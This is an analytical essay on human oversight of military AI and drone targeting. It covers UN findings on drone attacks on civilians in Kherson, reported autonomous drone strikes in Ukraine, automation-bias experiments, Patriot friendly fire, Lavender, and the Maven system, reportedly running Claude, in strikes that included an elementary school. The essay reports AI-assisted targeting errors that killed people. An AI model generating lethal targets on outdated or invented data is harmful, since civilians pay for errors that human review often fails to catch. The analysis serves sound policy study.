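An FPV pilot does the work of both a mortar observer and a mortar crew, without calling anyone. The Cove therefore argues that unless the army has a system to prevent it, anyone trained to fly an armed FPV drone becomes a targeting authority in practice, whatever their rank or knowledge of the rules of engagement. Most armies have not yet formally decided what qualifications a pilot needs for that role.

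Some Ukrainian units have again separated the job of finding targets from that of attacking them. A Ukrainian reconnaissance drone operator explained in October 2024 that the operator who spots a target reports it to the officer on duty, who orders a different pilot to attack it. This means a second person considers the target before the attack, without having to fly a drone into it at the same time.

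It is hard to say how common this is. The Cove calls it the exception. But the CSIS researchers Bondar and Mande describe a typical team that includes a commander, which would make some division of labour normal. Both may be right if many commanders approve a mission in general and leave the pilot to choose the target.

The Cove would make a separate observer the default for planned attacks, but it reports that the Ukrainian practice fails when there are too many targets and too little time for officers to keep up with requests, or when an unplanned target appears. Suppose an officer sends a pilot to attack a gun position, but the pilot finds it empty. The battery is running low, the drone will be lost anyway, and a van is driving along a nearby road. By the time the duty officer has looked at the van, it may be gone.

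The Cove reports that Russian pilots have attacked civilian or ambiguous targets when their drones' batteries were low and they hadn't found their assigned target. A pilot who may attack only the assigned target has to accept wasting the drone if they don't find it, which is harder in an army that rewards hits.

### What UN investigators found

UN monitors verified 3,030 civilian casualties from short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025, including 395 deaths. Russian attacks on Ukrainian-controlled territory caused about 89 per cent of the casualties. The rest were in Russian-occupied territory. The monitors could not produce reliable figures for Russia itself, where they had no access.

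| Where the victims were | Ukrainian-held territory | Russian-occupied territory |
|---|---|---|
| In cars and buses | 99 killed, 469 injured | 32 killed, 93 injured |
| Outdoors on foot, bicycles or mopeds | 83 killed, 638 injured | 9 killed, 48 injured |
| In ambulances or responding to emergencies | 2 killed, 34 injured | 1 killed, 4 injured |
| All circumstances | 334 killed, 2,353 injured | 61 killed, 282 injured |

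These figures are minimums and cover all short-range drones, most of which the monitors describe as FPV drones. More than half of the casualties were in the Ukrainian-held part of Kherson region, where the Dnipro river forms the front line.

The operators often had a good view of the people they attacked. The monitors studied more than 100 videos from Russian drones in Kherson region. Operators scanned large areas before homing in on moving cars, and in some cases they seemed to attack the first moving vehicle they saw. In October 2024 a 68-year-old man in Antonivka noticed a drone following his car and got out. He pulled at his grey hair to show his age, then put his hands up to show he was unarmed. The operator dropped a shell on him, and he survived with injuries.

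Some of the attacks may have been careless rather than deliberate. Men made up about two-thirds of the casualties from short-range drones, compared with 50 to 55 per cent of those from other weapons in Kherson region. The monitors suggest that operators may have assumed men were soldiers without checking. Soldiers on both sides also used civilian-looking cars, which made mistakes more likely. But an attacker who is in doubt must by law presume that a person is a civilian, so even careless attacks could be unlawful.

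A separate UN investigation reached the harsher conclusion that Russian forces had committed war crimes in their drone attacks in Kherson and, because the attacks were widespread and followed a policy, the crime against humanity of murder. For *They are hunting us* (2025), the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine interviewed 91 people from the affected areas and examined more than 300 videos. It found that the operators had seen their victims clearly and had meant to attack civilians. Telegram channels linked to Russian units declared a "red zone" in which any vehicle would be a target. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts of Kherson between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

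In October 2025 the commission extended these findings to more than 300 kilometres of the river and gulf, across three regions. Local authorities there reported over 200 deaths and 2,000 injuries since July 2024. Every type of short-range drone used in these attacks had a live-streaming camera, and the units responsible operated under a centralised command. Most of the drones the commission identified in Kherson were modified commercial models that dropped explosives and could fly home, rather than drones that explode on impact. Operators of both kinds could watch the target and decide whether to strike.

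The evidence has gaps. Russia did not answer the commission's questions, and investigators could not settle Russian allegations about Ukrainian attacks on civilians. The monitors had no Ukrainian drone footage to review. People posted the Russian videos to boast or to frighten residents, so the videos show that operators knowingly attacked civilians, but not how often operators recognised a civilian and did not attack.

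Short-range drone attacks have continued, killing 64 civilians and injuring 539 in May 2026, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). They killed 58 and injured 272 in August 2025, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Short and Long-Range Weapons Devastate Lives* (2025). Other weapons do more harm across Ukraine as a whole. Missiles and long-range drones caused most of the rise in civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, when 1,396 civilians died, according to UN News (2026).

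The Kherson attacks show that putting a person in the loop, with live video and the ability to stop, is not enough to protect civilians. The operators had much of what advocates of meaningful human control ask for, including good information and a positive decision to attack. But they apparently faced no prospect of punishment, and the commission found no sign that the Russian authorities had tried to stop them. Because human operators chose the targets, the attacks are not evidence about how well software chooses targets.

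The findings also complicate The Cove's account, which attributes the civilian deaths mainly to stress, poor images, a lack of training and the absence of a second person to check the target, though it also mentions a command culture that rewarded attacks. A duty officer who checks the target might well prevent an honest mistake, but would not protect civilians if ordered to hit anything that moves.

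One argument for autonomous weapons is that software would never attack an old man out of cruelty. But a commander who has declared a red zone could program a drone to attack every vehicle in it, and the drone would do so even where some human pilots might refuse the order. To find out whether autonomous weapons would harm fewer civilians, researchers would need a record of what those weapons do in similar conditions, and almost no such record exists.

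### The drones near Bakhmut

The little evidence available comes mainly from two cases. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about a test near the eastern towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in an autonomous setting called "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without further human input. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed."

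The drones sent back no video. Ukrainian forces later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The claim that these drones caused the deaths is therefore an inference from what was on the ground later. In a heavily contested area, another weapon could have been responsible.

The government in Kyiv has not confirmed the test and, according to Small Wars Journal, probably will not. The account therefore depends on a drone maker who may benefit from showing that his drones work. But his disclosure was awkward for his own government, which bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack. Other officials at the same event, hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, said that decision-makers were discussing looser rules with defence companies. The test probably took place, but the number of deaths is much less certain.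 León Castellanos-Jankiewicz omits this uncertainty in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), where he writes that the swarm killed at least two combatants.

If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the people who launched the drones controlled the time and place of the attack and very little else. A drone that attacks everything it detects doesn't distinguish soldiers from civilians. The attack could be lawful only if its planners had good reason to believe no civilians were in the area.

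Ukraine seems to have run the test only once. One academic told New Scientist that it must have shown that drones are militarily more effective with humans in the loop. That is possible, but the ban or the political risk could equally explain why Ukraine didn't repeat it.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The physical evidence is better for a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined wreckage from that attack and others, and described their findings to the New York Times.

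The drones were Molniyas, a small winged type. They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside the drones. These computers cost a few hundred dollars. According to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), Nvidia doesn't sell them in Russia, but buyers can get them through resale markets.

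The minicomputer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so the experts could examine its contents. They found images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course without satellite navigation or an operator. They said the code also showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. From this they inferred that an operator probably programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and that the drone probably picks out something to hit, such as a propane tank, as it gets close.

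The software probably didn't select the three people who died. The drone crashed into a wall and its wreckage killed them, according to Digi.no's Norwegian report on the investigation, *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. A pilot with live video might have seen the wall or the people and turned away. But a person had apparently sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and that decision put civilians in danger before the software selected any target.

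All of this evidence comes from one side in the war. The article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, but the Ukrainians showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. Bondar told the New York Times that the Nvidia chips were the best evidence yet that Russia is experimenting with AI.

The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but it doesn't prove that the drone chose its target. A drone could follow stored images to a fixed point and explode there without choosing anything. The claim that this one chose its target depends mainly on its code, which only Ukrainian experts have described. Even if they are right, it is debatable whether the drone was autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. It was autonomous if it was free to attack anything it recognised when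 it arrived. But if the operator had picked out the tanks at this particular station, they might count as a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous.

Investigators learned this much partly because some of the Russian drones failed to explode. A drone that works destroys much of the evidence and, without a link, leaves no video. Other autonomous attacks may therefore have gone unidentified. Ukraine says that Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that its own forces were testing AI that selects targets in Crimea. Nobody has reported any deaths there from the tests.

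### Who is getting these drones elsewhere?

Other armies are training soldiers to attack with FPV drones, most of which still need a pilot to choose the target. The Cove's warning is for Australian soldiers, section commanders and platoon commanders who have been "handed an FPV controller". A section commander is usually a corporal who leads about eight soldiers.

The US Marine Corps has set up an Attack Drone Team at Quantico, Virginia, to work out how Marines should use FPV drones and then teach the rest of the Corps. The Corps took a similar approach when it introduced a new infantry rifle. Its training chief has said that non-commissioned officers (corporals and sergeants) should get access to the drones once the Corps has settled the training standards. In September 2025 the Corps issued guidance on fielding one model, the Neros Archer. The guidance refers units to a pamphlet on how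 to use attack drones, which suggests that the Corps wants units to get instructions at the same time as the weapons.

The British Army has opened a drone academy with jHub, a defence innovation unit, to give soldiers basic FPV training. Its Land Warfare Centre also teaches the tactical use of drones. Soldiers who show that they can already fly can join the course without taking another one first. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, observed in July 2025 that this selects people keen to develop the skill. It also found that airspace restrictions and range safety rules had slowed training, so soldiers were getting less of the practice they need to target well.

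France has concentrated on production and can build FPV drones near the front in mobile workshops. An analysis of French exercises in early 2026 still found weaknesses in how the army fought with drones. Australia is developing its own training and rules at its Land Combat College.

These programmes cover flying in more depth than who may choose a target. By contrast, a soldier who directs air strikes for a Western army must complete extensive training and hold specific authority from a commander. An FPV pilot with a weaker warhead may need less training, but judging whether someone is a civilian is just as hard.

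The Cove expects AI-assisted terminal guidance to become standard within two to three years. Armies may not need new drones to add more autonomy. Small Wars Journal points out that a software update could give a weapon significant new abilities a week after it enters service, while military rules still assume that equipment stays much the same. A corporal who trained on a manually flown drone could then be operating an autonomous one with the same controller and no further training.

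## How often do people catch a machine's targeting errors?

A person who checks a machine's targets can prevent its mistakes only by noticing them. People often don't notice, partly because of automation bias, which takes two forms. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong cue, such as by approving a strike on a farmer's pickup that the software marked as a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the software gave no warning, such as by failing to intervene when a drone heads for a bus. Errors of commission are the main danger for an operator in the loop, and errors of omission for an operator on the loop.

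People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A reviewer who distrusts everything the machine proposes isn't much better at finding its errors than one who trusts everything. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

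In the 2000s, the engineer Mary Cummings studied automation bias in weapons control, using the task of redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight with a computer's advice. Most experiments on AI and decisions to shoot are much more recent, and their results differ widely.

### What experiments have found

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a simulated drone operation. Participants saw eight images, each for about two-thirds of a second and each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark and had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer, disagreeing at random half the time. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

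When the robot disagreed, 135 participants at a university changed their answers in 58.3 per cent of cases, and 423 people online did so in 67.3 per cent. At the university, the share of correct answers fell from 72.1 per cent before the robot disagreed to 53.8 per cent afterwards. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot had told everyone that it could make mistakes. People deferred almost as often to a plain machine that answered in a text box as to a humanoid robot with facial expressions.

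These participants could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory, so it was fairly sensible to give weight to a second opinion. Those who changed their minds had also been less sure of their first answers. The online participants' belief that the robot was better at the task than they were is harder to defend, because nobody had shown them any evidence of that.

In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail, and had seven or ten seconds for each picture. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, which the researchers said came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated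 people aged 25 or under who had done the same task in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn ran that survey in 2022 and published it in 2024.

In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. These figures seem to count every trial with an algorithm, including those where the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following it and civilians an 18.2 per cent chance. The gap remained after they adjusted for sex, age, experience of AI and skill in the practice rounds.

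Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they take as a sign that algorithm aversion is the more common problem. That figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and so had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell distrust of the algorithm from people's confidence in their own judgement.

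The cadets took account of what the researchers said about a system's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was said to have been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when testing was said to be still under way. The researchers see this as well-calibrated trust, which is partly fair. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so an arms company's exaggerated claims might have swayed the cadets just as easily.

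In the full nine-country survey, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, people with somewhat more relied on it too heavily, and the most experienced were more balanced. *Automation bias rates in military AI decision-making scenarios* (2026), a summary of the survey, reports that people with moderate exposure switched their answers to match the AI 25 to 29 per cent of the time. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a brief introduction to a new targeting system could make them more credulous.

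*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment for the Australian Army in which AI advice had no significant effect on trainee officers' decisions to shoot. The 81 trainees controlled a simulated remote gun and watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip a stranger appeared near the trainee's comrades, and the trainee either shot the stranger or held fire. Some clips carried a correct label of the kind that image-recognition software produces, some a wrong one and some none. The result was the same when the researchers blurred the footage.

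The trainees made serious mistakes of their own, and correct labels didn't prevent them. In one set of clips, the stranger produced either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. Using a model, the researchers estimated that trainees would decide correctly 94 per cent of the time for the rifle and 32 per cent for the camera, so most would have shot a person holding a camera. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first wrong one. This was reasonable, because half of the labels were wrong, but it means the experiment can't show how the trainees would have treated software that is usually right.

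*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is by far the largest test on military personnel. They built a close replica of a real targeting system and tried it on 2,015 people from the Israeli military. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system rather than from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky complains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that legal scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence, and that the assumption "risks becoming conventional wisdom".

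He has a point, though he also stresses that this is one study with clear limitations. Its main findings concern how willing people were to approve strikes, but someone can be reluctant to approve a machine's targets and still be bad at spotting the wrong ones. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) also pointed out that the participants knew researchers were watching. Another reader noted from the paper's tables that vengefulness towards the enemy made people more likely to approve strikes, which is worrying for any army that has just suffered an attack.

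People may defer to human advisers as readily as to machines. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced an imaginary choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. About 48 per cent changed their decision after advice from the assistant, whether robot or human. The dilemma had no correct answer, so this measures how easily advice sways people, not how well they catch errors. But it suggests that replacing the software with a human adviser wouldn't by itself make the person who approves strikes more independent.

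### Can students stand in for soldiers?

People can catch some of a machine's errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments from many fields and found nine that showed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays small sums for short tasks, so workers earn more by hurrying. These workers had no stake or expertise in the problems they were given. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none.

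That fits the difference between Holbrook's volunteers and the West Point cadets, but the two groups also did different tasks. The cadets could picture the aircraft again and compare its features with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to have noticed a symbol that disappeared within a second. The whole gap therefore can't be attributed to military training. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures" and call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

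Cadets are the right age for the job, at about 22 on average, but they are future officers at a selective academy. Many of the people who launch small drones are privates and corporals with less education and shorter training. For this reason, Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers. No participant in these studies was exhausted or under fire. Surveys of more senior people don't fill the gap. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) found that officers at two American war colleges trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose and a human kept some control, but it measured their opinions rather than how often they catch errors.

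The experiments also contain far more machine errors than a working system would. The Australian trainees saw a wrong label within minutes, whereas someone who has approved 200 good targets in a row has little reason to expect a bad one next. An older review that Kahn and her colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

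The larger gap in the evidence concerns errors of omission. The West Point experiment could not measure them because cadets could revise an answer only after receiving advice, and none of the other experiments tested them directly. These are the errors to expect from an operator who watches an autonomous weapon and must spot a problem unprompted. Such operators have the hardest task, but the best recent evidence covers them least.

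### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Some of the clearest evidence from a real war comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Crews of the Patriot, an American ground-based air and missile defense system, shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado, one of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq on the night of 22 March. According to McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), the Tornado's crew completed their checks and began their descent towards an airbase in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the Tornado an electronic request to identify itself and received no reply. The Patriot's crew then launched a missile in what they believed was self-defence, and neither airman had time to eject.

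The Patriot's operators were newly trained, according to a British defence ministry report that Flight International summarised. Their battery was working alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Their screen displayed the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. Icons don't show the reasons for a conclusion, and the operators had little time to look for them, since a real anti-radiation missile would soon have hit their radar.

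The Patriot crew had a second cue that fitted the computer's classification, the aircraft's failure to identify itself, so this is not a textbook case of automation bias. British investigators suspected a power failure in the Tornado's identification equipment, although it had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally. They also said that the Patriot's criteria for classifying a missile were too loose for the known threat from Iraq, and that the operators should have had better instruction. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Both findings can be true, in which case most of the blame lies with the people who wrote the procedures and trained the crew.

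On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery's radar after the battery had targeted it.

Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a Pentagon advisory panel, called the Patriot's operation "largely automatic" and said that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". This approach made sense for heavy missile attacks, when people can't keep up. But in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software had classified 99.99 per cent of those sorties correctly and mistaken the other one in 10,000 for missiles. It would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so crews would have been wrong to trust its alarms, nearly a third of which would have been friendly aircraft.

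The panel also found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. If the crews had known how unreliable it was, they might have given less weight to an aircraft's failure to respond.

Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* recounts that after the second shooting, commanders barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic mode and told pilots to use a more reliable, unencrypted identification signal. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control by changing the software, displays and training, and by creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. The panel did not want to remove the automation, because the Patriots had intercepted at least eight of the nine missiles. Giving operators more oversight and control also couldn't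 have saved the Tornado by itself, because the Patriot crew had itself made the decision to fire.

### Lavender

In Gaza, Israel has used Lavender, a decision-support system that marks people as suspected militants. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report in the Israeli magazine +972 that personnel in the early days of the war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, although it made errors as much as 10 per cent of the time. According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that a reader posted on Schneier on Security, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks, and many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. If one in ten of those targets was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes.

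The Israeli army rejected this account, saying in 2024 that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, adds that in the Israeli army only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues partly side with the army. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

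If commanders knew that about one target in ten was wrong and accepted it, then an analyst who approved the list quickly was following policy. The errors would be the result of the commanders' decision rather than automation bias, but the same people would have been killed. The army has not published the rate at which reviewers rejected Lavender's suggestions, which would help settle the dispute.

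The Israeli experiment doesn't settle the question either, because participants who hesitate over an imaginary strike may behave differently weeks into a war, with a long queue of targets and a superior who wants them approved.

### Maven, the school in Minab and the Chinese ship

The United States used the Maven Smart System heavily in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that Maven was running Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, and helped to generate and prioritise targets. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). He added that AI could shorten processes from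 hours or days to seconds.

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the system, and that there are still questions about Maven's role. Palantir responded with upgrades meant to make Maven recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November.

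If outdated data was the cause, the software may have worked as its engineers intended, because it accurately reported an old record. A reviewer who checked Maven's proposal against the same record would have found that they matched. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have needed a recent image or someone who knew the town. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to control such decisions.

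The same month, CNN reported a less deadly case from the Iran war. The American military had prepared to board a Chinese ship that it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, based on an "entirely false" intelligence report by an analyst who had used AI and misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

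Keating acknowledges that CNN didn't establish how the analyst had used AI, so it is premature for him to say that this appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. The software may have invented the cargo, or the analyst may have misread an accurate summary. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source. The boarding party never reached the ship, so somebody did catch this error, though very late.

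These cases involve three different faults, which need different remedies:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely example | What a reviewer needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The software works as designed, but on false or outdated information | The school in Minab | Newer information from a separate source |
| Bad software | The software misreads the information it has | The Patriot's classification of the Tornado | The sensor readings, and knowledge of how the software fails |
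| Poor review | Someone approves a target although the evidence at hand shows it is wrong | Lavender, if +972's sources are right | Time to look, and freedom to refuse |

The Chinese ship can't yet be assigned to a single row. Most disasters probably belong in more than one. The Tornado, for example, was lost because of loose software criteria, a misleading lack of an identification signal, and poor training.

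### What an imperfect check achieves

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer rejects 40 per cent of the wrong targets and, by mistake, 4 per cent of the right ones. The reviewer therefore rejects 20 wrong targets and approves 30, and rejects 38 right targets and approves 912. The army carries out 942 strikes, and 30 of them (3.2 per cent) hit the wrong target. Without review, 5 per cent would have.

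The numbers are invented, though 40 per cent is close to how often Holbrook's university participants stuck to their own answer when the robot disagreed. This reviewer is clearly worth having, because they prevent 20 wrong strikes. But 38 of the reviewer's 58 rejections, about two-thirds, are wrong. A commander who hears mostly about good targets being rejected may well press the reviewer to approve more.

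The calculation is optimistic because it treats every error as equally easy to catch. If 25 of the 50 wrong targets come from an outdated record that the reviewer also relies on, the reviewer will probably catch none of those. Catching 40 per cent of the other 25 would stop 10 wrong strikes, and the remaining 40 would go ahead.

Better software helps, but reviewers may become less alert as they come to trust it, which would reduce the benefit. Halving the software's errors to 25 would cut the wrong strikes from 30 to 15 if the reviewer stayed just as alert. If the reviewer instead caught only 10 per cent of the errors, 22 or 23 wrong strikes would remain, and about half of the improvement would be lost.

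The number of targets matters more than the error rate. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If 5 per cent of the system's targets were wrong and a reviewer caught 40 per cent of the errors, an army that struck every approved target would hit about 550 wrong targets a year. The human-led process could hit at most 100. The estimate of 550 assumes that the reviewer is as careful with the fiftieth target of the day as with the first.

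## How many weapons can one person supervise?

Attack drones are cheap, but trained operators are scarce. The British Army has several hundred trained operators in total, while a single platoon in some French units may have several hundred FPV drones, according to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the London think tank RUSI. The obvious solution is to give each operator more weapons, but how many one person can supervise depends on what the operator has to do for each weapon.

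### Fan-out

Engineers call the number of machines that one person can supervise effectively fan-out. The standard formula comes from research on ground robots:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore acceptable performance. If a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, its operator can help six others in the meantime. The fan-out, or number of drones one person can supervise, is therefore 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7.

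This assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. In practice drones have to wait, as Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out. They added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of 20 seconds cuts the fan-out in the example from seven to four, because 120 ÷ 40 + 1 = 4.

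A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed a problem. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in a simulation. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer trainees, each supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Unnoticed problems caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, while busy operators caused 35 seconds. Some participants forgot to fire and left a drone circling, while others let one fly into a danger zone. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. Only three people tried each version of the software, so these percentages are rough.

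Estimates for other tasks are somewhat higher. In early experiments with simulated search robots, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). Researchers still use fan-out to choose fleet sizes. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of inspection drones, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for 5 to 51 seconds at a time. Those figures imply that one pilot could manage roughly nine to twelve drones. But Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that the older fan-out models are too optimistic, partly because they mix up what the robot can do with how the person behaves.

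All of these numbers probably overstate how many attacks a person can judge, because correcting a route is usually quicker than working out whether the people around a truck are soldiers. Suppose each drone finds a possible target every two minutes and the operator needs a minute to judge it. The fan-out is then three, before counting the time drones spend waiting for the operator. The formula also uses averages, but drones that reach a village together will find possible targets at about the same time. A drone can often circle until the operator is free, but its target may drive away in the meantime.

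A deeper problem with using fan-out for attacks is that a hasty decision counts the same as a good one, because the formula treats an interaction as finished once the machine is performing acceptably again. An operator who approves every strike in two seconds would have a fan-out of 61. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the targets came with the mission plan, so participants had little reason to ask whether a target was legitimate.

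### Approvals form a queue

People can work on only one complex problem at a time, so requests for approval form a queue. Queueing theory, which call centres use to decide how many staff they need, also applies to operators. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes work on a simulation in which one person supervises aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles.

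Suppose an operator receives three requests a minute on average and takes an average of 15 seconds to review each. The operator is busy for 45 seconds in every minute, or 75 per cent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

The waits are much longer than the spare time suggests. If requests arrive at random and review times also vary randomly (many short, a few long), the average wait before a review starts is:

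wait = review time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) = 15 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 45 seconds

The operator is idle a quarter of the time but can't save that time for the next burst of requests. If every review took exactly 15 seconds, the average wait would be half as long, but still longer than the review itself.

The table gives results for other speeds, all at three requests a minute. The last column gives the share of requests that the operator would decide within 15 seconds of receiving them.

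| Average review | Operator busy | Average wait before review | Decided within 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 25% | 2 seconds | 89% |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 10 seconds | 53% |
| 15 seconds | 75% | 45 seconds | 22% |
| 18 seconds | 90% | 162 seconds | 8% |
| 20 seconds | 100% | Grows without limit | Falls towards zero |

If each review takes 20 seconds, requests arrive as fast as the operator can handle them. Every burst of requests then adds to a backlog that the operator can't reliably clear.

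Suppose that each target is available for only 15 seconds, perhaps because a vehicle is about to reach a built-up area. With 15-second reviews, the operator decides about 22 per cent of requests in time. If the weapon needs approval to attack, the army loses the other 78 per cent of targets. If it attacks after 15 seconds unless someone objects, it begins those attacks before the operator has finished checking them. Deleting expired requests would shorten the queue but would not change either outcome.

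The easiest remedy is to review faster. Cutting the average review to five seconds would let the operator answer 89 per cent of requests in time, and the system would appear to work well. Michael Carey says in his article for the Lieber Institute that approving a machine's targets in seconds often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". He is right about the danger, and an army could fall into it without anyone ordering operators to be careless, because shorter reviews let them answer more requests in time.

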